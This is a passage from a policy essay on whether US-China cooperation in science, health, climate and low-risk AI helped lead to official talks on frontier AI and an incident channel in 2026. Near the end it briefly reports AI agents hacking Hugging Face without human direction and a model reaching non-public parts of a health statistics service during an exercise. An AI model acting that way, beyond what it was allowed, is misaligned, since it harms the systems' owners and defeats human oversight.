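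Hecker argues that the laboratory discussions, along with other unofficial contacts, "could have built a foundation for more productive official discussions on arms control". He is defending a program he helped create and a laboratory he ran. But he has made some 40 visits to China and knew the people on both sides, so his view deserves more weight than a general belief in the power of science.

Some of what Hecker thinks the exchange might have achieved was also tried through other contacts. Chinese weapons scientists went on meeting American academics after 1999, and Hecker ran workshops with them in Beijing for years after leaving Los Alamos. They worked on preventing nuclear terrorism and shared their assessments of North Korea's bomb. He cites a review by Brad Roberts, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which found that semi-official talks on nuclear policy had helped each side understand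 the other's thinking but had not significantly reduced mistrust or produced lasting changes in policy. Perhaps the laboratories would have done better with steady official support, but better relations between scientists would not have changed the gap between the two arsenals. China has about 600 nuclear weapons and the United States about 5,200, and Beijing says this difference is why it will not join arms talks.

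China's weapons academy also began working with Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, shortly before the American exchange, and never stopped. Hecker searched Russian publications and found a great deal on science relevant to weapons but very little on safety or safeguards. China has shown little interest in three-way arms control with Russia and the United States. Decades of trust between weapons scientists evidently did not prevent China from expanding its arsenal.

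### What the critics feared

The security objections to the American exchange had some basis. In 1999, an official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified information about American warheads by spying, and that this had probably sped up its own work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended properly assessing the laboratory contacts, because they might help with nuclear safety and with preventing the spread of weapons. Hecker, who reports these findings, complains that Congress ignored that recommendation. He also says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

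A more difficult objection is that legal visits helped a rival build a better weapons laboratory. A critic could accept all of Hecker's account and still conclude this. Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors were less interested in particular weapons than in how American laboratories worked, for instance how scientists there test computer models against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons academy as a modern research laboratory much like the American ones, with a graduate school that had 1,266 students in 2021. Hecker tells this story to show that China succeeded mainly through its own efforts, not by theft.

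Critics make similar complaints about civilian research. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) reports that in 2017 American officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents from projects under the 1979 agreement that China had commercialized with no commercial benefit to the United States.

### Disease control

Public health produced some of the best results of the relationship. CSIS credits joint research with helping to prevent millions of birth defects and improving the seasonal flu vaccine. Public health is also a useful test for AI, because in both fields governments want early and honest warnings from each other when something goes wrong.

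Chinese officials failed to give such a warning when SARS, a deadly new respiratory disease, broke out in late 2002. Afterwards the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention expanded its Beijing office and helped train Chinese epidemiologists. When a new strain of bird flu began infecting people in 2013, China reported it within weeks and shared the virus's genetic sequence. This openness seemed to be a result of the decade of cooperation.

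Cooperation on infectious disease did not last. The Congressional Research Service notes that China reportedly withheld some flu strains that American vaccine makers needed, and that in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The United States was also pulling back. Its disease-control office in Beijing lost roughly two-thirds of its staff in the three years before the COVID-19 pandemic, and an American epidemiologist who had worked inside the Chinese disease-control agency left in July 2019 without a successor.

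In the first days of January 2020, the heads of the two agencies spoke by telephone about the outbreak in Wuhan. The Americans offered to send experts, but China did not let any in until February, when two Americans came as members of a World Health Organization team. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome on January 11, which allowed laboratories everywhere to begin work on tests and vaccines.

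The years of cooperation therefore made the telephone call easier, but they did not get American experts into Wuhan. Without the staff cuts that some people blame, the office might have picked up rumors sooner, but it could not have overruled the Chinese officials who decided whom to admit. If a serious accident happened at an AI laboratory, its government would have many of the same reasons to keep foreigners out, and a history of joint work on medical imaging would probably do little to persuade it to let them in.

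### Climate

Climate was the other large field of civilian cooperation. In 2009 the two governments founded a joint research center on clean energy, which over ten years involved more than 1,000 people from American universities, laboratories and companies. Officials in both countries praised it, although the Congressional Research Service records complaints from American companies that it helped Chinese rivals in areas such as electric cars. In November 2014 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their emissions targets together, which helped prepare the Paris climate agreement a year later. This was an important result, but it extended cooperation within climate rather than to another field.

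The Biden administration hoped to keep climate talks separate from its quarrels with Beijing. In September 2021 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that this was impossible. Wang compared climate cooperation to an oasis that would sooner or later turn to desert if desert surrounded it. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended climate talks, military talks and cooperation against illegal drugs. The climate talks resumed in November 2022, after Biden and Xi met in Bali.

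The fields were certainly connected, but the connection carried over a dispute about Taiwan. China's behavior also resembles that of the United States in the 1970s. The Americans had used science as an incentive because China needed it, and China suspended climate talks because the Americans cared about them. The more a government values a harmless project, the more tempted its rival is to threaten it.

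### What remains of the science agreement

The 1979 agreement is still in force, in a much reduced form. The two governments normally renewed it every five years, though the 21st Century China Center notes an interruption from 2016 to 2018 while they negotiated over intellectual property. In 2023 they could agree only on short extensions, and the agreement lapsed on August 27, 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) reported that they signed an amended version on December 13, which runs for five years from the date of the lapse.

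The United States asked for the main changes. The new text covers only work between the two governments in the hard sciences, whereas the old one also encouraged work between universities and in the social sciences. It adds rules on sharing data and a provision that neither side should arbitrarily detain the other's researchers or stop them from leaving the country. The two governments' decision to include that provision in an agreement on subjects like geology suggests that 45 years of cooperation had built little trust.

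According to Beijing Review, the agreement still covers climate, oceans, geology, and data on influenza and air quality, but excludes AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. The State Department similarly said that it covers only basic research, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. A joint AI program for forecasting floods would therefore probably need its own arrangement. Han and Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post that the revised agreement had apparently still failed to satisfy Republicans.

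Little now happens under the agreement. CSIS described cooperation between the two governments as "highly constrained" and expected it to stay so in the short term, partly because export controls have expanded and Washington has cut research funding. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), a favorable account published in May by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, listed mostly student programs, teaching seminars and talks between experts. In July 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of foreign research institutions it accuses of problematic activities. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reports that 88 of the 130 institutions listed are Chinese. The additions included Fudan University, which Yang Fujia once led.

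Warmer relations between the two leaders have not yet revived scientific cooperation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang wrote that President Donald Trump's May 2026 visit had brought no major breakthrough in science and technology. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists eight points the two sides agreed on when Xi went to Washington in September. They include tariff cuts, a dialogue on AI and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, but no joint work on science, health or climate.

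### A training center in Beijing

In January 2011, when relations were better, the United States and China agreed to build a center near Beijing for training people to protect nuclear material. The center opened in 2016 and is still in use. It teaches guards and technicians from across the Asia-Pacific region to detect intruders and stop smugglers.

On July 28 and 29, 2026, days after the Pentagon updated its list, American and Chinese experts met at the center for a Track II dialogue on nuclear security. The American organizer was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit whose board had included Yang. NTI says strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on the subject, and that the experts, who have met several times since 2018, are continuing the discussion.

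Thorpe, a fellow at the organization, reports that the participants agreed that humans should remain involved in every decision that AI helps make inside nuclear facilities, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency should have the money and authority to govern such uses. Both delegations also insisted that nuclear facilities should be off limits to military attack. None of this binds either government. But the experts were discussing a dangerous use of AI in a building that their countries had put up together for another purpose, a modest example of an institution outlasting the relations that produced it. Thorpe thinks the two governments would find it extremely hard to build a similar center today.

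## What have partnerships on low-risk AI led to?

Governments and UN agencies have run joint projects on low-risk uses of AI since 2018, long enough to see what followed. These projects were in nearly the same fields that Sun proposes for China and the United States. The most ambitious one was between allies. When Americans and Chinese met, most came as experts rather than as government representatives.

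### A partnership between friends

On January 27, 2023, the US State Department and the European Commission signed an "administrative arrangement" on AI for the public good. Sullivan (2023) promised integrated research in five areas: extreme weather, emergency response, health, electricity grids and agriculture. An American official quoted in China Daily (2023) said, for example, that the US and Europe both collect data on where people generate and use electricity, and that a common AI model trained on all of it would help grid operators maintain power in bad weather.

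The plan also included research on privacy-protecting technologies, some of which let two parties train a model together without sharing their data. This makes the arrangement more relevant to frontier AI than its subjects suggest, because inspectors of a frontier model would also need to get information from data that its owner will not release.

But the arrangement was never open to rivals. In the European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023), Commissioner Thierry Breton said the work was based on "common values and interests". The two sides would share their findings with poorer countries that held the same values.

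The results were modest. In April 2024 the Trade and Technology Council, then the US-EU forum for such subjects, reported that working groups had set milestones for weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction. The council has not met since, and neither side appears to have published a finished joint model.

At the same meeting, the council announced a dialogue on testing methods between the EU's AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute. Among the AI partnerships, this is the best candidate for low-risk work leading to safety work, since it came 15 months after the arrangement and through the same forum. However, the council had already adopted a joint roadmap for measuring AI risks in December 2022, a month before the arrangement. Officials were working on risk and public benefits at the same time, and there is no sign that the work on public benefits led to the work on risk.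 Neither kind of work kept the allies in agreement for long. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign the joint statement that the EU signed.

### Experts in UN focus groups

The United Nations brought rivals closer together. Its telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), sets up "focus groups", temporary bodies that anyone with relevant knowledge can join. The groups write reports and draft methods for others to turn into standards, and they cannot bind a government.

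The WHO and the ITU started a partnership on AI for health in 2018. It held 19 full meetings before closing in 2023, according to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, and produced 36 documents on ethics, regulation, technology and clinical testing. One early meeting was in New York and another in Shanghai. A researcher from a Chinese government institute was a vice-chair, and an official of the US Food and Drug Administration led the work on regulation. So Chinese and American specialists worked on the same documents.

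Much of that work dealt with a problem that also arises with frontier models. If a developer tests a program for reading skin photographs on public cases, the program may already have been trained on them and so look better than it is. The group therefore wanted to keep a set of cases secret, run each program on them and publish the scores. To do this, its members had to agree for each disease on what a correct answer was and who would guard the cases.

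Of all the low-risk projects, this one comes closest to practice for testing frontier models, yet no agreement on frontier testing appears to credit it. A company wants its medical program to score well, but it would prefer that a test for dangerous abilities find none. A model might also be capable of more than such a test reveals.

In July 2023 the two agencies and the World Intellectual Property Organization turned the group into a permanent body, which WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* describes as a "resilient, long-term institutional structure". Nearly 400 people from 42 countries took part in its first meeting, which according to ITU ran in Riyadh from October 30 to November 2, 2023. Those dates overlap with the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on November 1 and 2, so anyone hoping to carry trust from one meeting to the other in person could not have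 attended both in full.

The permanent body has since lost the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026 for reasons unrelated to medical AI.

The ITU, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme began a similar group in December 2020 to study how AI could help with natural disasters such as floods, avalanches and plagues of insects. The ITU and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began another on digital farming in 2021. Both groups wrote technical reports and then finished, and a successor took over the work on disasters in 2024. Anyone could join, so Americans and Chinese could both contribute, but neither government had to promise anything.

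### A club for democracies

France and Canada had wanted an international body on AI since 2018. The Trump administration stayed out at first, fearing that the body would burden companies with rules. It joined in May 2020, partly because it wanted democracies to stand together against China's uses of AI. The Global Partnership on AI began the following month with 15 members, including India, Japan and the EU.

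Neither China nor Russia ever joined the partnership. Members had to support the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The obstacle for China was political. The requirement did not by itself disqualify China, which had endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's through the G20 in 2019.

Experts in the Global Partnership on AI wrote reports and ran small projects on subjects such as climate change, drug discovery and the future of work. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI program, and the combined body had 44 members. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system in which companies report how they follow a code of conduct for advanced AI. This counts as frontier safety work, although reporting is voluntary and nobody inspects the companies. But the G7, a group of seven large democracies, wrote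 the code in 2023 for its own reasons, and the OECD could have collected the reports without the partnership.

### Chinese and American weather models in Reading

Weather forecasting is the most surprising case because it involves American and Chinese companies that could hardly have signed a contract with each other. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which serves 35 mostly European countries, publishes ERA5, a free reconstruction of several decades of the world's weather. An AI model can learn from this record how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next, and then produce a ten-day forecast in minutes.

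Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions since 2019, trained its Pangu-Weather model on 39 years of the ERA5 weather record. Google, Nvidia and Fudan University, which the Pentagon put on its list in July 2026, used the same record to train their models. From 2023, the European centre ran these models itself from the same starting conditions and published the forecasts together, so anyone could see which did best. The centre also learned from the models, and in February 2025 it began issuing forecasts from its own AI model.

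The rivals each built a model at home and released it, rather than working together in the ordinary sense. The centre in Reading, a third party that both sides trusted, checked their claims, much as British physicists once checked a Soviet tokamak. This was easy because the centre could download each model in full. Frontier developers guard their model files more closely than anything else they have, so the arrangement could not extend to them without a way to test a model while its owner keeps it.

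The WMO is behind all this. Its 193 members, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed in 2021 to exchange a core set of observations freely. China's weather agency has also offered developing countries an AI-based early warning system called MAZU, which it presented at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. This aid is useful, but it goes from one power to its partners and doesn't involve the United States.

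| Partnership | Members and dates | Output | Did rivals work together? | Later frontier safety commitment, and evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US arrangement | US State Department and European Commission; signed 2023, apparently inactive | Milestones, no published joint model | No, allies only | EU–US dialogue on testing (2024). Same forum, but its work on AI risk started first |
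| Health focus group | Open to all; 2018–23, now a permanent UN initiative | 36 documents, methods for testing medical AI | Yes, as experts | Bletchley Declaration (2023). Later in time, no known link |
| Disaster focus group | Open to all; began 2020, successor since 2024 | Technical reports | Could take part as experts | None with a known link |
| Agriculture focus group | Open to all; began 2021, finished | Technical reports | Could take part as experts | None with a known link |
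| Global Partnership on AI | 15 members in 2020; part of the OECD with 44 members since 2024 | Reports and small projects | No, China and Russia outside | OECD reporting on advanced AI (2025). Same institution, but the G7 began the code |
| AI weather models | WMO's 193 members; European centre serving 35 countries; continuing | Open data, public comparison of models | Exchanged models through a third party | None with a known link |

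The rows would look more favorable if the test were whether cooperation led to further gains in the same field. Health experts got a permanent body, and forecasters got better forecasts. Only two rows show a plausible institutional connection to frontier safety, and both involve countries that were already friendly.

### Two resolutions in 2024

Diplomats at the United Nations tried to agree on the benefits of AI in general, a broader aim than joint projects. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries gain the skills and equipment to use AI. The United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions, and both passed without a vote.

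This was a rare courtesy in a bad period. But both resolutions are non-binding and leave out military uses, so a government that meant to race ahead with frontier AI had no reason to withhold its support.

Four months after the second resolution, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolutions may have helped, but the timing fits a general improvement in relations at least as well, because the two presidents had agreed in November 2023, before either resolution, to hold official talks on AI. No official has publicly attributed the nuclear statement to the work on the resolutions.

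In the same cordial year, UN members also planned two lasting bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on governing it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the General Assembly created them, again without a vote, in August 2025, by which time the American government had changed.

### The American vote against a panel

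Minkara explains that the panel has 40 members from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and publishes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such a matter.

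Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* quotes the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace, who called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". China, Russia and most American allies voted in favor. Two Americans and two Chinese still sit on the panel in a personal capacity. This is another example of the second grade of carry-over, contact between experts, though the U.S. government openly opposes the institution where it happens.

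The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Its co-chairs were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia (United Nations, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. The co-chairs' summary focused mainly on gaps in access to AI, skills and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation.

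These subjects are serious, and most of the participating countries care about them more than about frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing power and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A government without any of these can contribute little to a limit on training but would benefit greatly from a share of the equipment, so forums that include nearly every country tend to discuss sharing. The United States and China, the two governments that could limit frontier AI, would have to agree on limits in a smaller forum.

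### China's organization, and the American answer

China has also built its own institution focused on the benefits of AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the organization a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping launched in 2023.

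The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. More countries signed on July 31, including Vietnam, Iran, Brunei, Togo, Sudan, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University (2026). The organization had 38 members by mid-August, but the United States has not joined.

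China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6 (Beijing Daily, 2026), making China the first country to ratify it. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (Cao and Sun, Xinhua, 2026). Xi has promised 5,000 training places over five years.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists promoting safe and ethical AI among the organization's aims, alongside wider access to AI services. But none of the published aims would limit what China or anyone else may train, and most members have no frontier models. The organization might one day help spread safety standards to countries that import Chinese models, but it can't settle anything between China and the United States while only one of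 them is a member.

Washington's response shows that cooperation on AI's benefits can go badly. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals, with Japan, Britain, Israel and three other founders. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate American statement on the opportunities of AI, and the State Department then drafted a letter to them. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported in August that the United States was preparing to exclude countries from its coalition if they also joined the other side. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a similar account.

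*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) quotes one line of the draft, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft doesn't name China or its organization, and as of mid-August nobody had sent it. Officials may since have changed or dropped it. Even so, they had spent time on a plan to make countries choose between two groups that both talk mainly about AI's benefits.

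Training places and free models win friends for whoever provides them, which gives a rival reason to resent them. The proposal for joint projects leaves out this kind of carry-over. The same trade account reports that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. If China and the United States ran the training program together, neither could use it to win friends for itself. That is probably the best diplomatic argument for making such a project joint, but it is also a reason neither has offered to.

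### Did a wider agenda keep rivals at the summits?

The AI summits allow a rough test of two predictions. One is that discussing AI's benefits keeps rivals in the talks long enough to discuss its dangers. The other is that benefits displace safety from the agenda. The summits began with AI's dangers and broadened their agenda each time, which is the reverse of the order that advocates of low-risk projects recommend.

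Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park, specifically to discuss frontier AI. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also supported a scientific report on the risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to test new models before release.

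The hosts of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made the strongest safety commitments of the summit series. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a pledge to work on shared thresholds. China attended their meeting but did not sign it.

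France and India chaired the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and devoted most of it to jobs, public services, energy use and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and the United States did not sign. Britain did not sign either, partly because it thought the statement did too little to address national security.

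The New Delhi summit of February 2026 went furthest toward cooperation on low-risk AI. Its declaration covers wider access to AI, economic growth, science and skills, with security as one theme among several. Eighty-eight countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed it. Companies made new voluntary promises, but these were to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

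| Summit | Main emphasis | United States | China | Commitments on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier risks | Signed | Signed | Shared statement of catastrophic risk, scientific report, testing deal without China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Signed | Did not sign the ministers' statement | Company thresholds, work on shared thresholds |
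| Paris, February 2025 | Public benefit, jobs, energy | Refused | Signed | No new ones by governments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, growth, skills | Signed | Signed | No thresholds or limits; voluntary work on trustworthy AI |

The first prediction fits the summit record poorly. Both powers signed at the summits with the narrowest and broadest agendas, and each declined to sign one text in between. Nothing in this record suggests that they needed AI's benefits on the agenda in order to meet. The two governments had no joint program on low-risk AI before Bletchley, yet both signed a declaration there about catastrophic risk.

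The second fits the table better, since the safety commitments weakened as the agenda grew. But four summits are a small sample, and other things changed too. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his government disliked international rules on AI. It would probably have refused a strong safety text whatever else was on the program. France and India also had their own reasons for preferring other subjects. The wider agenda may have been as much a result of declining interest in safety as a cause of it.

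Some evidence suggests that the broader agenda itself did harm. Britain, which had started the summit series, refused to sign the Paris text partly because of what it omitted. The promises companies had made in Seoul also fell due at the Paris summit, but with many other subjects on the agenda, little time went to checking who had kept them.

The signatures in New Delhi are also weak evidence of trust, because a hostile government would have found the declaration just as easy to endorse. The United States endorsed it the same month it voted against the UN's scientific panel, and a senior US official told the summit that his country rejected global governance of AI. The draft letter about choosing sides followed six months later.

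By July 2026, international discussions of AI had split further into separate forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists events from a period of about six weeks. The G7, which does not include China, seated the heads of frontier AI companies beside its leaders at Évian in France. The United Nations held its Global Dialogue in Geneva, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai. The United States has not joined the organization founded in Shanghai.

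Bengio's group, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has kept working through all of this. It published full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with an advisory panel of experts sent by about 30 countries, including China. The reports place no limits on anyone, but the work has kept Chinese and Western specialists engaged on the dangers of AI. The summit that led to it had barely discussed low-risk applications such as farming, health care and storm forecasting.

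## Did low-risk projects prepare the current talks on frontier AI?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. This is the third grade of carry-over, official talks about dangerous capabilities, plus a confidence-building measure. The nearly three years of diplomacy before the agreement show hardly any sign that joint work on health, farming or weather prepared it, and some sign should appear if it had.

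### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. They also restored contacts between their militaries and restarted cooperation against fentanyl. The AI talks were part of a package meant to steady relations after a bad year, which began when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Technology policy officials led the American side, and the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. This fits Geopolitechs' account that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to support the overall relationship, while Washington came to discuss security. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. They also reportedly dismissed American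 worries about advanced AI as theoretical.

The dialogue had no second round under Biden. A former American official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) urged the incoming Trump team to resume it but found the team uninterested.

The Geneva talks support one of the better arguments for low-risk projects. Beijing wanted broad cooperation, so a few joint projects might have given it a reason to return. But its main complaint was about chips, and a successful joint project on something like crop monitoring would not have resolved that.

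### The nuclear statement

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already published such a policy for its own weapons in 2022, and newspapers had predicted a joint pledge before the Woodside meeting. China had suspended official talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, so the statement did not result from a well-functioning nuclear dialogue.

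Neither government has published a record of how it negotiated the sentence. Experts from the two countries had been discussing AI and nuclear weapons for years, and those discussions may have helped. But MacCarthy and Schonander offer the simplest explanation, that each government had already decided on the restraint for its own reasons.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The Trump administration changed its mind about talks in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found previously unknown weaknesses in software. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* reports that "shared alarm" over Mythos in both capitals led officials to quietly explore an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that May. A White House official told The Hill that nobody had yet decided what the channel would look like or how formal it would be.

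The Trump-Xi summit settled little. China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Alarm explains why the leaders chose to discuss AI, but probably not why they were able to. A contributor to DigiChina's forum describes the summit as another step in six months of mutual de-escalation, after a fierce confrontation in spring 2025. The United States had eased its controls on some AI chips, and China had suspended export controls on rare earths until November 2026. Mythos and the trade war did not coincide, so it is hard to say whether Mythos would have led to talks during the trade war.

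Another explanation, which Asia Times (2026) attributes to Chinese commentators, is that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. If they were right, cooperation on AI's benefits contributed to the talks by adding to that fear. But American officials were already discussing a channel in May, two months before the partnerships.

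### A dialogue inside the trade talks

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first dialogue on AI between the two governments under Trump. The plan remained in place after September 8, when American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models. Beijing denied the accusation.

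Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, met at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York on September 20. They had been bargaining over tariffs since May 2025. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the AI dialogue was part of the eighth round of talks under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

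Here, the trade talks did carry over into talks on frontier AI, a more dangerous subject that the same officials took up in the same meetings. But the trade talks were not a low-risk joint project. Each government joined them because the other could hurt its economy, the United States with tariffs and chip controls and China with its control of rare earths. Regular contact evidently helped, though there is no sign that it made either side trust the other.

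Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, published by Xinhua, includes establishing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the American terms are much the same, but that they call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and state that both sides agreed to use that name. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

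The two governments published different accounts of the name they had agreed on. The disagreement may be trivial, but it is a little awkward for governments that hope to warn each other about incidents.

Neither list of results includes a joint project in science, health or farming. The only wording that could allow for one is "benefits". If this dialogue leads to civilian AI projects, they will have followed the safety talks rather than prepared them.

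### What the channel is for

The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to finish a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported it alongside the AI safety agreement, and both address a similar fear, that one side will misread an incident. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents acting without human direction had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether this was an accident or an attack. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies center where Sun works, warns that when countries distrust each other, a government could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation.

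Sun told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two countries don't have to establish strategic trust before creating the warning system, and only have to admit that they are both vulnerable. Sun also recommends pilot projects on epidemics and farming, but he apparently doesn't think they have to come before the warning system.

George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, was less sure. He thought the meeting was a success but told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". He expected later meetings to take up harder subjects, such as weapons.

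A channel is also useless if nobody answers. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the two governments could easily set up the system as a confidence-building measure, and that the main doubt was whether they would use it well.

The channel also needs rules, and nobody had published any by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. The same report cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

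Lim and Kok point out that the plan also has no role for the private sector. This matters because a government can't warn a rival about an incident involving a company's model until the company has noticed it and told the government. EconoTimes describes one such incident in June, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise.

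### Did the November round take place?

The two governments had promised another exchange in November, and the leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen on the 19th. Nine days before the meeting, Bessent said in a speech that it would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models. A fuller version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), specifies that he meant testing before release, and that he also expected them to share practices for keeping human judgment in charge.

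Trump and Xi discussed AI, but it is much less clear whether their officials held a session of the dialogue. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Neither that account nor the reported remarks of Trump and Bessent after the meeting mention a session or the incident channel. Officials may have met quietly, but neither government's public account of Shenzhen includes any result from such a meeting.

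It is unclear what the two leaders agreed to. Trump told NBC that it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but that the two had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

Bessent gave a more definite account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. That would go well beyond the statement on nuclear weapons. But within a few sentences he moved from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", which could exclude many decisions, including those about most drone strikes. The Chinese account says only that AI should remain under human control and doesn't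 mention military decisions. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

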